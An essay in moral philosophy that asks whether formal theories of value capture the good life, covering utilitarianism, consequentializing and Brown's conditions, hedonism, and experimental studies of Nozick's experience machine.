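# Can a formal theory of value capture the good life? Utilitarianism, its critics and the case for judgement

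## What a theory of value claims, and four tests of whether it succeeds

A theory of value is a general account of which things are good and how to tell which of two outcomes, or two lives, is better. Philosophers have argued over such theories since antiquity. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood, 2015) begins with Plato's *Philebus*, in which one side holds that the good for every living creature is pleasure and Socrates answers that it is thought, intelligence and similar things. The best-known modern theory is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Utilitarians add up how well each individual fares in an outcome and call the outcome with the largest total the best. They count an act as right if nothing else the person could have done would have had a better outcome.

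Part of utilitarianism's appeal is its exactness. Its verdicts follow from the statement of the theory and the facts about how each individual would fare, without further judgement. A theory of value with this property is a formal theory. Opponents of formal theories disagree about where they go wrong. Some think that every formula so far has left out real goods. Others object to putting friendship and relief from pain on a single scale, or doubt that anyone could live by the formula even if it were true. A tradition that draws on Aristotle holds that people come to know what is good through experience and judgement.

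### Value, right action and well-being

*Value Theory* (Hurka, 2014) distinguishes the two main branches of ethical theory by their subject matter. The theory of the right covers claims about actions, such as that keeping promises is right and lying is wrong. The theory of value covers claims about states of affairs, such as that pleasure is good and pain is bad. A state of affairs can be bad even if nobody acted wrongly, as when a woman suffers pain in an accident that no one could have foreseen.

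Consequentialism connects the branches by holding that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. A consequentialist therefore needs a theory of value to judge any act. Most opponents of consequentialism need one too because, as Hurka points out, they accept some duty to bring about good outcomes alongside their other duties. Some also hold that killing one innocent person to save five is wrong, and they explain this by the value of life itself, which they think gives people a duty to preserve life and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. So a person can fully accept a theory of value and still reject consequentialism.

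The word "good" also has two senses that need separating. Well-being is what is good *for* a person. The goodness of an outcome as a whole is what philosophers call "good simpliciter", meaning good without any "for". Heathwood uses both notions in the claim that it is a bad thing when the wicked are well off. The wicked man's life goes well for him, and the outcome is worse because it does. One may disagree with this claim, but it is not a contradiction, so the two notions at least appear to be different.

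Several philosophers have tried to explain "good for" in terms of "good simpliciter", or the reverse. G. E. Moore suggested that "my own good" can only mean that my having some thing is good simpliciter. Utilitarians tend to treat the goodness of an outcome as the sum of what is good for each individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) notes that this second approach needs more work than it seems to. A day in the sun in the wrong outfit can be bad for a tan line, but no utilitarian wants to include what is good or bad for tan lines in the sum. The theorist therefore has to specify whose good counts, which is already a claim about value.

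Monists hold that there is only one basic good, and pluralists hold that there are several. A basic good is good in itself, and its goodness does not derive from the goodness of its parts. Money is not a basic good, because it is worth having only for what it buys. A good life is not a basic good either, because although it is good in itself, its goodness derives from the goods it contains. The simplest form of monism is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. W. D. Ross, a pluralist of the early twentieth century, listed four goods: virtue, innocent pleasure, knowledge, and the allotment of pleasure to the virtuous and pain to the vicious. The last is a feature of the whole outcome and need not make anyone's life go better.

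Whether a theory of value is monist or pluralist depends on why it says things are good, not on how many goods it lists. Suppose a philosopher lists knowledge, courage and friendship, and says each is good because it perfects human nature. Heathwood classes her as a monist, since one feature makes everything on her list good. A pluralist has to hold that the things on the list are good for different reasons.

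Hurka does not think monism should be favoured because it is simpler. He agrees that a theory should unify its values where it can, but he sees no reason why the facts about value must be simple, and he would not drop a value that seems compelling just to shorten the list. That seems right as far as it goes. Simplicity can break a tie between two theories that fit considered judgements equally well, but it is a poor reason to reject those judgements.

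### Utilitarianism in three parts

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, took utilitarianism apart so that critics could aim at one piece of it. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, set out the pieces:

1. Consequentialism: the choice of actions depends on the goodness of their outcomes.
2. Welfarism: the goodness of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it.
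3. Sum-ranking: of two outcomes, the better is the one with the larger sum of well-being.

A person can reject one part of utilitarianism and keep the others. Suppose policy A leaves each of three people with a well-being of 6, while policy B leaves them with 12, 5 and 3. The totals are 18 and 20, so a utilitarian picks B. Someone who finds B worse because one person drops to 3 is rejecting only sum-ranking. She might judge outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, as economists do when they apply one reading of John Rawls's theory of justice, and she would still be a welfarist and a consequentialist.

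Now suppose that B comes about through theft, and that the three numbers already include everything the victims feel and lose. A critic who thinks the theft itself makes the outcome worse rejects welfarism but can still be a consequentialist, because consequentialism allows violated rights to count against an outcome. Another critic may agree that B is the better outcome but think it is still wrong to steal to bring it about. She rejects consequentialism, though she may accept the other two parts.

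Sen and Williams also describe the parts as successive restrictions on information. Welfarism reduces everything true of *n* people, including their plans, ties, histories and rights, to *n* numbers, one for each person's utility, which here means her level of well-being. Sum-ranking adds these numbers into a single total, which does not record who has what. Taking an average does not restore that information. Consequentialists then judge acts, rules and institutions by that single number. Sen and Williams say that persons count as individuals here no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

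Losing information is not enough to make a theory objectionable, since every general principle excludes something, as Sen and Williams themselves say. A critic has to show that the excluded facts matter to how good an outcome is or to what someone ought to do. Under the three-part analysis, the critic must also specify which. Sen did this in an earlier paper, *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), which criticises utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism.

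### Rankings and utility functions

All three parts presuppose that outcomes can be ranked from better to worse. Decision theorists, who study the reasoning behind choices, usually use rankings to represent one person's preferences, but the same logic applies to claims about what is really better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations. Her ranking is *complete* if, for every two options, she ranks one above the other or ties them. It is *transitive* if *x* ranks at least as high as *z* whenever *x* ranks at least as high as *y* and *y* at least as high as *z*, so Cardiff must rank at least as high as Amsterdam. A utility function gives each option a number, with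 higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for ties.

For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. If both conditions hold, the options can be placed in a line, with ties sharing a place, and numbering the places from the bottom up gives a utility function. Conversely, any two numbers are comparable and "at least as large as" is transitive, so a ranking that matches the numbers must be complete and transitive. If the traveller had also ranked Amsterdam above Cardiff, Amsterdam's number would have to be both lower and higher than Cardiff's.

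Both conditions are open to dispute. It is not obvious that two more people learning to read must be better than, worse than or exactly as good as two more people reaching the age of sixty. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and one such pair makes a ranking incomplete. A pluralist who values pleasure and knowledge can say that a life with more of both is better, and leave some pairs unranked where one life has more pleasure and the other more knowledge. Her ranking is incomplete but consistent, and Sen and Williams deny that the gaps make her irrational. On their account it is enough to choose an option when no other is better. They give the example of Buridan's ass, which in the old story starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them. Its mistake was to take neither, since having no hay was plainly worse than having either stack.

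The usual challenge to transitivity involves a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbours may call each neighbouring pair equally good. Transitivity then implies that the first cup is as good as the last, but she clearly prefers the first. The philosopher John Broome argues that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". If so, the drinker was wrong to treat a difference too small to taste as no difference in value. That reply is more convincing for betterness than for preference, because the main evidence of what she prefers is how the cups seem to her.

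The numbers in a utility function can carry more information or less. *Ordinal* numbers convey order only. For the traveller's ranking, 1, 2 and 3 do as well as 1, 2 and 100. *Cardinal* numbers also convey the relative size of the gaps, and the usual way to find them is to offer gambles. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If she values a lottery by the utility of each prize weighted by its chance, Bangkok sits at

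1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

If we instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Even cardinal numbers do not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may agree on the ranking and on the 3/4, though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. A person's choices do not determine how her unit of well-being compares with anyone else's. Sum-ranking must therefore also assume that these units are comparable across people, and Sen and Williams note that with weaker comparability the utilitarian ranking is incomplete.

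The word "utility" causes confusion because its meaning has changed. Early economists used it for a quantity of pleasure. Modern decision theory starts with a ranking of options, and a utility function merely represents that ranking. Having a utility function is therefore no evidence for monism. A pluralist who recognises five basic goods and can rank every combination of them may have one too, and its numbers would not measure the amount of any single thing.

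### Four tests

To ask whether a formal theory can capture the good life is to ask up to four different things of it.

1. Right verdicts: the theory gives the correct answer in every case.
2. Explanation: it identifies what makes that answer correct.
3. Guidance: a person who has to act can use it to decide.
4. Finite statement: it consists of a finite set of principles, which someone could write down.

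Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses investing to distinguish defining success from guiding action. "Buy low and sell high" defines success in the stock market. It correctly sorts good trades from bad ones, gives the reason (the profit is the gap between the two prices), and is very short. But an investor can't act on it, because whether today's price is low depends on later prices. She can follow the advice "Have a diversified portfolio", but it doesn't define success, since a diversified investor can lose money and a reckless one can get rich on a single company's shares.

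In ethics, a principle is a *standard* if it states what makes acts right, and a *guide* if people should use it to decide what to do. Most utilitarian philosophers regard their principle as a standard but not a guide, while Immanuel Kant seems to have meant his supreme principle of morality to be both. Proof that nobody can calculate total well-being in time to act would show that utilitarianism is a bad guide, but would not refute it as a standard. However, someone who has only a standard still needs another way to decide what to do. A guide need not be a mechanical procedure, since a rule can be useful even when applying it takes judgement and sensitivity.

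A set of verdicts can be correct without explaining why they are correct. Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So if there are correct verdicts at all, a catalogue could in principle describe every possible situation in full non-moral detail and give the correct verdict on each. It would be no use as a theory, because it would not separate the facts that matter to a verdict from those that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that supporters and opponents of moral principles generally agree that such a catalogue would not count as a set of moral principles.

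The philosopher Richard Holton has described a position on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Someone who holds this position can give a general reason for every verdict she reaches, but she can never finish writing the theory down. The verdicts of a formal theory in the full sense must follow from a statement that someone can actually give.

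Aristotle doubted that ethics allows so much exactness. Near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, he wrote that a discussion is adequate if it is as clear as its subject matter permits, and that different inquiries, like different crafts, call for different degrees of precision. His first reason was that fine and just actions vary so much, and opinion about them fluctuates so much, that people come to think they exist only by convention. His second was that good things fluctuate too, because they harm many of those who have them. Some men, for example, have been ruined by their wealth. He added that generalisations in ethics hold only for the most part.

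A hedonist can accept the example of wealth without changing her formula. Wealth is good as a means, so she can agree that it sometimes ruins people and explain this by the pain that follows. Variation would be a problem for a formal theory only if the value of basic goods also varied. Perhaps it does, since some philosophers hold that pleasure is good only when a virtuous person enjoys it. But a theorist can add that condition to the theory, making it longer but no less exact. Variation defeats a formal theory only if no finite list of conditions can capture it. Aristotle's two grounds are reasons to take that possibility seriously, but they do not establish it.

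## Whether any moral view can be written as a ranking of outcomes

A consequentialist can answer many counterexamples by adding conditions to her ranking of outcomes. Suppose someone objects that breaking a promise is wrong even when it would make people slightly happier. She can agree, and count a broken promise as a bad feature of any outcome that contains one. Philosophers call this consequentialising. The theorist takes whatever a moral view treats as relevant to right action, builds it into the ranking of outcomes, and tells people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome they can. If this works on every moral view, no verdict about a particular case can refute consequentialism, because some ranking of outcomes will always fit the verdict.

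The procedure needs a broad notion of an outcome, because a broken promise that nobody discovers may have no bad effects. Consequentialisers therefore count as part of the outcome everything that would be true if the person acted, including the fact that she broke her promise. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's example that someone's having told a lie is a consequence of her lying, even though the lying doesn't cause it.

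### Dreier's and Portmore's case

Dreier and the philosopher Douglas Portmore claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a way to construct one that guarantees the verdicts match. The counterpart ranks the outcome of every act that the original view permits above the outcome of every alternative that it forbids, and an act is right if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

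Portmore and Dreier want the result for different reasons. In a 2007 passage quoted in Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Portmore hopes to keep what is compelling about utilitarianism, roughly the idea that people may always bring about the best outcome, and to drop its repugnant verdicts. He thinks the consequentialised version of a moral view can be better than the original. Dreier thinks the two versions are the same view in different notations, just as one temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Schroeder points out that these positions conflict, since a view cannot be more attractive than itself.

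### Breaking one promise to prevent five

Suppose that if Ann keeps a promise, five other people will each break one of theirs, and if she breaks it, all five will keep theirs. The promises are equally important and nothing else is at stake. Many people think Ann should keep her promise. But if each broken promise counts as one unit of badness, the outcome scores −5 if she keeps it and −1 if she breaks it, so she ought to break it.

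Giving Ann's promise a weight of 6 solves only her case, where keeping it now leads to −5 and breaking it to −6. Ben, one of the five, might later be able to stop Ann and four others from breaking their promises by breaking his own. With Ann's promise at 6 and everyone else's at 1, keeping his promise leads to −10 and breaking it to −1. Ben's promise would need a weight above 10, and then Ann's 6 would be too small in the original case. Baumann uses a smaller version of the example to show that no weights work in both cases, because each promise would have to outweigh the other.

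Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each person her own ranking. In Ann's ranking, the outcome in which she keeps her promise and five others break theirs is above the outcome in which she alone breaks hers. A bystander's ranking reverses that order. This does not make Ann an egoist, since keeping the promise may be bad for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual rationale is that people have a special responsibility for their own promises. Many who hold such views also think it would be wrong for Ann to break one promise today to avoid breaking five next year. To match that verdict, her ranking must also change over time.

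### Brown's three conditions

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) asks which moral views fit a single ranking that everyone shares. He treats an outcome as a possible world, a complete way things might be. For a person *i* facing a finite set of options *A*, he writes R*ᵢ*(*A*) for the options that are right. He defines a view as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, for every person and every set of options, R*ᵢ*(*A*) contains all and only the top-ranked options. He deliberately keeps this definition generous. He does not require that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best, and he lets "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise.

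Brown proves that a view meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

1. Agent neutrality: R*ᵢ*(*A*) = R*ⱼ*(*A*). If two people face the same options, the same options are right for both.
2. No moral dilemmas: R*ᵢ*(*A*) is never empty. In every choice, at least one option is right.
3. Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is wrong in every choice in which *x* is available.

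A single ranking guarantees all three. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from choices between pairs, counting *y* as at least as good as *x* when *y* is right in a choice between the two. The ranking is complete because at least one option in each pair must be right.

To see that the ranking is transitive, suppose it is not, so that *y* is at least as good as *x*, and *z* is at least as good as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*. Then *x* is right and *z* is wrong when they are the only options, so by dominance *z* is wrong when all three are available. If *y* were right among the three, dominance would make *z* wrong when only *y* and *z* are available, but *z* is right there because it is at least as good as *y*. So *y* is wrong among the three, and by the same reasoning so is *x*. No option is then right, which violates the second condition. A similar argument shows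 that the right options in larger sets are the highest-ranked ones, and agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

Ann's and Ben's duties violate agent neutrality. If both face a choice between a world in which only Ann breaks her promise and one in which only Ben breaks his, Ann must choose the second and Ben the first. Brown makes the point with rights, which many people think they must not violate even to prevent more violations by others.

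Brown also considers whether individual rankings could rescue the idea of a single good. Two runners in a race both aim at winning, though different events would count as a win for each. Perhaps, in the same sense, everyone ought to maximise one thing, the good relative to the person acting. Brown represents this by ranking pairs, each made up of a world and a person. But a moral view's verdicts determine only how Ann's pairs compare with one another and how Ben's compare with one another, not how Ann's compare with Ben's. Many rankings therefore fit the verdicts, and none of them is *the* good. He concludes that on such views each person has something different to maximise. This is a reason not to call the views consequentialist in his sense, but a theorist can still write them down as a family of rankings.

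The second condition excludes the view that violating a right is always wrong, if people sometimes cannot avoid violating some right. Dreier replies that a view with such dilemmas is implausible, so his thesis need not cover it. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, accommodates dilemmas by letting the ranking run in a circle. If A's outcome is better than B's, B's is better than C's and C's is better than A's, every option is worse than some alternative and therefore wrong. But if transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", as Broome argues, such a circle does not rank outcomes from better to worse. Peterson would also allow gaps in the ranking, though Brown answers that an option is permissible if nothing available is better.

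Dominance fails on the view that an act is right if its outcome is good enough. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the highest total well-being available. If the options have totals of 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the option with 80 is wrong. Replace the 120 with 60, and the threshold falls to 80. The option with 80 is now right, even though the option with 100 is still available. A fixed ranking would have to place the option with 80 both below the option with 100 and level with it.

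A more familiar view also violates dominance. Many people think a person with a severe headache may give her last aspirin to a stranger whose headache is mild, even though taking it would relieve more pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how consequentialisers accommodate this view with two rankings, one by everyone's well-being and one by the well-being of everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both. Taking the aspirin is better on the first ranking and giving it away is better on the second, so both are permissible.

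Each of these defences loosens what counts as a ranking of outcomes. If rankings may differ from person to person, change with time and with the options available, come in pairs and contain cycles, it is hard to think of a moral verdict they could not match. But Brown warns that "an act is right if and only if it maximises the good" would then mean no more than "an act is right if and only if it is right". With a single shared ranking, consequentialism is a substantive claim that conflicts with several common moral views.

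### Rankings without a utility function

A person who thinks no benefit can justify breaking a promise needs a ranking that gives promises strict priority. Such a ranking orders outcomes as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A ranking can contain a strict priority without any infinite numbers, although philosophers sometimes say that it gives a broken promise infinite disvalue. Some rankings of this kind have no utility function that represents them.

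The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose each outcome contains an amount of liberty *x* and an amount of comfort *y*, each a real number from 0 to 1. More liberty is always better, and comfort only breaks ties. This ranking is complete and transitive. Now suppose a utility function *u* represented it.

1. For every level of liberty *x*, the outcome (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*, 0), so *u*(*x*, 1) is larger than *u*(*x*, 0). Between any two different real numbers there is a fraction, so choose one between these two and call it *q*(*x*).
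2. If *x′* is larger than *x*, then (*x′*, 0) is better than (*x*, 1). So *q*(*x′*) is larger than *q*(*x*), and every level of liberty has a different fraction.
3. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers from 0 to 1. But one can number all the fractions first, second, third and so on, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list contains every real number from 0 to 1. So *u* does not exist.

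The argument requires the good ranked first to vary continuously. Broken promises come in whole numbers, so a ranking that puts promises first and comfort second does have a utility function. One is *y*/2 − *n*, where *y* is comfort and *n* is the number of broken promises, because comfort can never add more than a half and each broken promise takes away one. These numbers give the right order but can mislead when there is risk. If we weight them by probability, a one per cent chance of breaking a promise is worth taking for enough extra comfort. Peterson notes that many defenders of duties and rights would reject that trade, and that Robert Nozick explicitly rejected it for rights.

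Debreu's result does not rule out consequentialising, because Brown's definition requires a ranking but does not require numbers. A person can rank outcomes by liberty and use comfort to break ties. A pair of numbers for each outcome is enough to do this, even though no single number can replace the pair.

### From matching a view to capturing it

Peterson gives numbers to five things Brutus could have done about Caesar. Murdering him and doing nothing are both forbidden and get 0. Forcing him to resign and imprisoning him are permissible and get 1. Kindly asking him to resign goes beyond what duty requires and gets 2. Anyone who already knows these verdicts can write down the numbers, but the numbers don't help anyone work out the verdicts. Peterson himself says that a consequentialist must also show that the numbers depend on the consequences.

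A ranking made in this way passes only one of the four tests of a formal theory, the test of right verdicts, and only if the original view passed it. Brutus cannot use the ranking as a guide, because he has to know what is forbidden before he can place his options in it. It also explains nothing, since murder gets 0 because it is forbidden. And if the original verdicts came from someone's good judgement and follow no finite set of principles, the ranking cannot be stated finitely either and is just another catalogue of cases.

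Writing a moral view as a ranking of outcomes can still be useful. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, does this with his own duty-based theory so that he can extend its verdicts from cases of certainty to cases of risk. This guides decisions under risk, but only with an added assumption about how to weigh outcomes by their probability. Schroeder points out that a Kantian who judges the principle behind an act, and not its possible outcomes, may have no reason to accept that assumption.

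The same verdicts fit theories that do not rank outcomes. Baumann describes how to "deontologise" a consequentialist theory by replacing its ranking with a list of commands, one for each kind of case. Portmore notes that a Kantian could match utilitarianism's verdicts by claiming that we treat people as ends in themselves exactly when we give everyone's interests equal consideration in maximising total utility. If a ranking, a list of commands and a Kantian principle can all give the same verdict in every case, the verdicts cannot show which of them explains why the acts are right.

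Dreier would reply that the ranking shows what a view's defenders value, whatever they say. He imagines someone who agrees with Rawls that equality helps to make an act right but does not make an outcome good. A consequentialist who calls equality good would give it the same role in deciding what to do. Dreier thinks the two would soon realise that they did not really disagree, because we have no idea of a good outcome apart from our idea of what to choose.

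Schroeder answers that goodness may be only one of the things that make an option worth choosing. His example is a view that Nozick sketched, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one person's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. That difference gives someone who holds this view a good reason to call only happiness "good".

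Putting both elements into one ranking also hides differences between wrong acts. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. On many views she acts wrongly but brings about a better outcome than she could have done permissibly. In a combined ranking, her act might sit just below the permissible ones, next to that of someone who gives slightly too little to charity. The ranking would not show that only the doctor's act did more good than the permissible alternatives. This seems to matter even if every verdict is correct, because the two people may deserve different responses.

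Portmore avoids some of these problems by starting with judgements about which outcomes a person ought to prefer, rather than deriving the ranking from verdicts about acts. He then revises both kinds of judgement until they fit together. Suppose a mother thinks that she ought to turn her daughter in to the police, but also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. On Portmore's approach, she has to give up one of these judgements. Because the ranking can conflict with a verdict, it has content of its own and might explain something. But it is no longer guaranteed to match every plausible moral view.

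Critics also think that consequentialising gets the explanation backwards. Ross held that broken promises are bad because it is wrong to break them. Christopher Howard made a related objection in 2021 with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless someone kills a sixth. He argues that if killing the sixth is wrong, it is wrong because of that person's value, not because the killer prefers clean hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the consequentialiser's answer: respect for the victim explains why one ought to prefer not to kill her, and that preference explains why killing her is wrong. This answer is consistent, but it relies mainly on respect for the victim, and a critic can fairly ask why that respect cannot make the killing wrong directly.

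Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, doubts that a ranking of outcomes gives the same verdicts as the moral view it is meant to represent. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee only because it suits him. A just customer pays because she owes the money. Both do the right thing, but on Hurley's reading of Aristotle only the just customer acts justly, and on his reading of Kant only she acts as duty requires. A ranking that leaves out their reasons misses these verdicts. Consequentialisers often reply that such verdicts are about a person's character, not her act, and Hurley acknowledges that scholars disagree about how to read Kant here. Consequentialisers could instead include the reasons in the outcome. But then the best outcome is the one in which the person does the right thing for the right reasons, and identifying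 it already requires Aristotle's or Kant's account of what those are.

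## Pleasure and desire as complete accounts of a good life

Utilitarians rank outcomes by well-being, so they need an account of well-being that doesn't depend on verdicts about right action. The two best-known monist accounts are hedonism and the desire theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Defenders of each intend it as a complete account. Hedonists hold that anything else that improves a life does so by bringing pleasure, while desire theorists hold that it does so because the person wants it.

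### Hedonism

Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, states the simplest form of hedonism in three parts:

1. Every pleasure is good in itself for the person who feels it, and every pain is bad in itself for her.
2. The value of an episode of pleasure or pain depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts.
3. The value of a life for the person living it is its total pleasure minus its total pain.

Two hours of pleasure at intensity 3 and one hour of pain at intensity 4 come to 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. This calculation requires a scale whose zero is the point at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The traveller's scale of holidays would not be enough, because its zero is arbitrary.

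One argument for hedonism is that what is good for a person should have some connection with what seems good to her, and pleasure seems good to nearly everyone. Another is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit someone who gets no enjoyment from it, directly or indirectly. Hedonists can also explain why knowledge, friendship and freedom look like separate goods, since most people enjoy having them. They can compare any two of these goods by their effects on pleasure and pain.

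Critics of hedonism have long objected that the pleasure a torturer takes in his work seems bad. Hedonists can agree that this pleasure is morally vile and has terrible causes and effects, and still hold that it is good for the torturer. Heathwood adds that this may help explain why such cases offend us, since the torturer gets a benefit he does not deserve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a harder case, in which a soul waiting to be born may choose eighty years of a rich human life or the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. By the arithmetic above, a long enough oyster life must be better. Some hedonists accept this conclusion, while Mill tried to avoid it by ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity.

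### The argument from an omitted good

The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. A second businessman has exactly the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Most people think the first man has the better life. The argument against hedonism is then short:

1. If pleasure is the only basic good, two lives with the same balance of pleasure over pain are equally good for the people who live them.
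2. The two businessmen's lives have the same balance.
3. The first man's life is better for him than the second man's is for him.
4. So pleasure is not the only basic good.

A critic can use this form of argument against any theory that recognises only one good, by finding two lives that contain equal amounts of it but are plainly not equally good. The argument is valid, and the second premise is true by stipulation, so a hedonist has to reject the third. But the argument doesn't show which good is missing, which might be truth, love or achievement, or how much it matters.

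Hedonists can reply that we imagine the second man finding out and being miserable, which would make his life worse. Heathwood reports Thomas Nagel's answer that hedonists cannot explain why the discovery should upset him. He would presumably be upset because he thought the deception had been bad for him all along.

### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick's more famous case, from 1974, has a different structure. He imagined that neuropsychologists could float you in a tank and give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, you would think it was all really happening. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay behind. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because we want to do certain things and be a certain way, not merely to have the experience of it.

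Kagan's two lives contain equal pleasure, but Nozick's machine offers more pleasure in exchange for reality. The argument from people's refusal to plug in has several steps:

1. Life on the machine would contain far more pleasure than the life a person would otherwise lead.
2. If hedonism is true, the machine life is therefore better for her.
3. Even when they set aside their responsibilities to others, the great majority of people prefer reality.
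4. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
5. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
6. It is good enough to outweigh the extra pleasure, so hedonism is false.

The fifth step is easy to overlook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that some readers infer what is valuable directly from what most people value, which is invalid. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that someone who doesn't is making a mistake. The argument is respectable as an inference to the best explanation, but then it fails if another explanation is better.

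Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, objects that the thought experiment presupposes a desire theory and that its results therefore cannot count for or against any account of well-being. This seems too strong, because a critic of hedonism can treat preferences as fallible evidence of what is good without holding that preferring something makes it good. The critic can also ask which life would be better for someone rather than which life people would choose, as later experimenters did.

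### Testing the machine

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case. He asked students to imagine that they were already on a machine and could unplug, and varied what he told each group of 24 about their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose reality when he told them nothing about it. The figure was 50 per cent when he said they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco in reality, and 13 per cent when he said they were in a maximum-security prison. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

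Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's own scenario, which De Brigard had not put to any of his groups. He surveyed four first-year classes in marketing and philosophy, and each student answered one of seven versions of the scenario. In Nozick's version, 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) chose reality, but about a third of those 66 rejected some stipulation of the case, for example by worrying that the machine might not work properly.

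Weijers then wrote a version meant to remove the bias. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one permanently. This time, when asked which option is best for Boris, 54.5 per cent of about 80 students chose the machine.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) puts the shift between Nozick's version and this one at 40 percentage points. He attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant features of the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally. Even if the last two changes work only by reducing status quo bias, that bias accounts for only 24 of the 40 points.

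Later results vary with the wording. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) gave people a short version of Nozick's case, and 71 per cent chose reality. Weijers tried a cleaned-up version on 140 Americans recruited online, and only 58 per cent did. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, the share choosing reality fell to 32 per cent. This fits Basil Smith's earlier argument that people in De Brigard's study may have stayed on the machine to keep their relationships. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77 per cent of the 1,642 philosophers who responded were against entering and 13 per cent were in favour. But Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions than other people, and ignored the thought experiment's stipulations about as often.

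### What status quo bias leaves standing

The evidence of bias weakens the fourth step of the argument. If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, their choices should depend little on whether they started inside or outside the machine, but they depend on it heavily. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds aversion to risk as another possible influence. The 84 per cent is therefore not a sound measure of how much people value reality.

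People who choose to stay on the machine may still value reality. In De Brigard's version the machine is the status quo, which gives them a reason to stay that has nothing to do with pleasure. In the case of Boris, more than 45 per cent chose reality for him even though the machine offered far more enjoyment. Anyone who accepted the story and thought that only pleasure was good for Boris would have chosen the machine.

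People who chose the machine need not be hedonists either. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone may think reality is good in itself and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. This would explain why so many more people would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. A majority for the machine therefore shows at most that reality matters less than a great deal of pleasure, whereas hedonism requires that reality not matter in itself at all.

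To test that, Cosker-Rowland rewrote Boris's story so that both lives would be equally long and happy, which makes it the same kind of case as Kagan's. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. The form had no box for "it makes no difference", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. But participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice did not matter. Most wrote that reality matters in itself.

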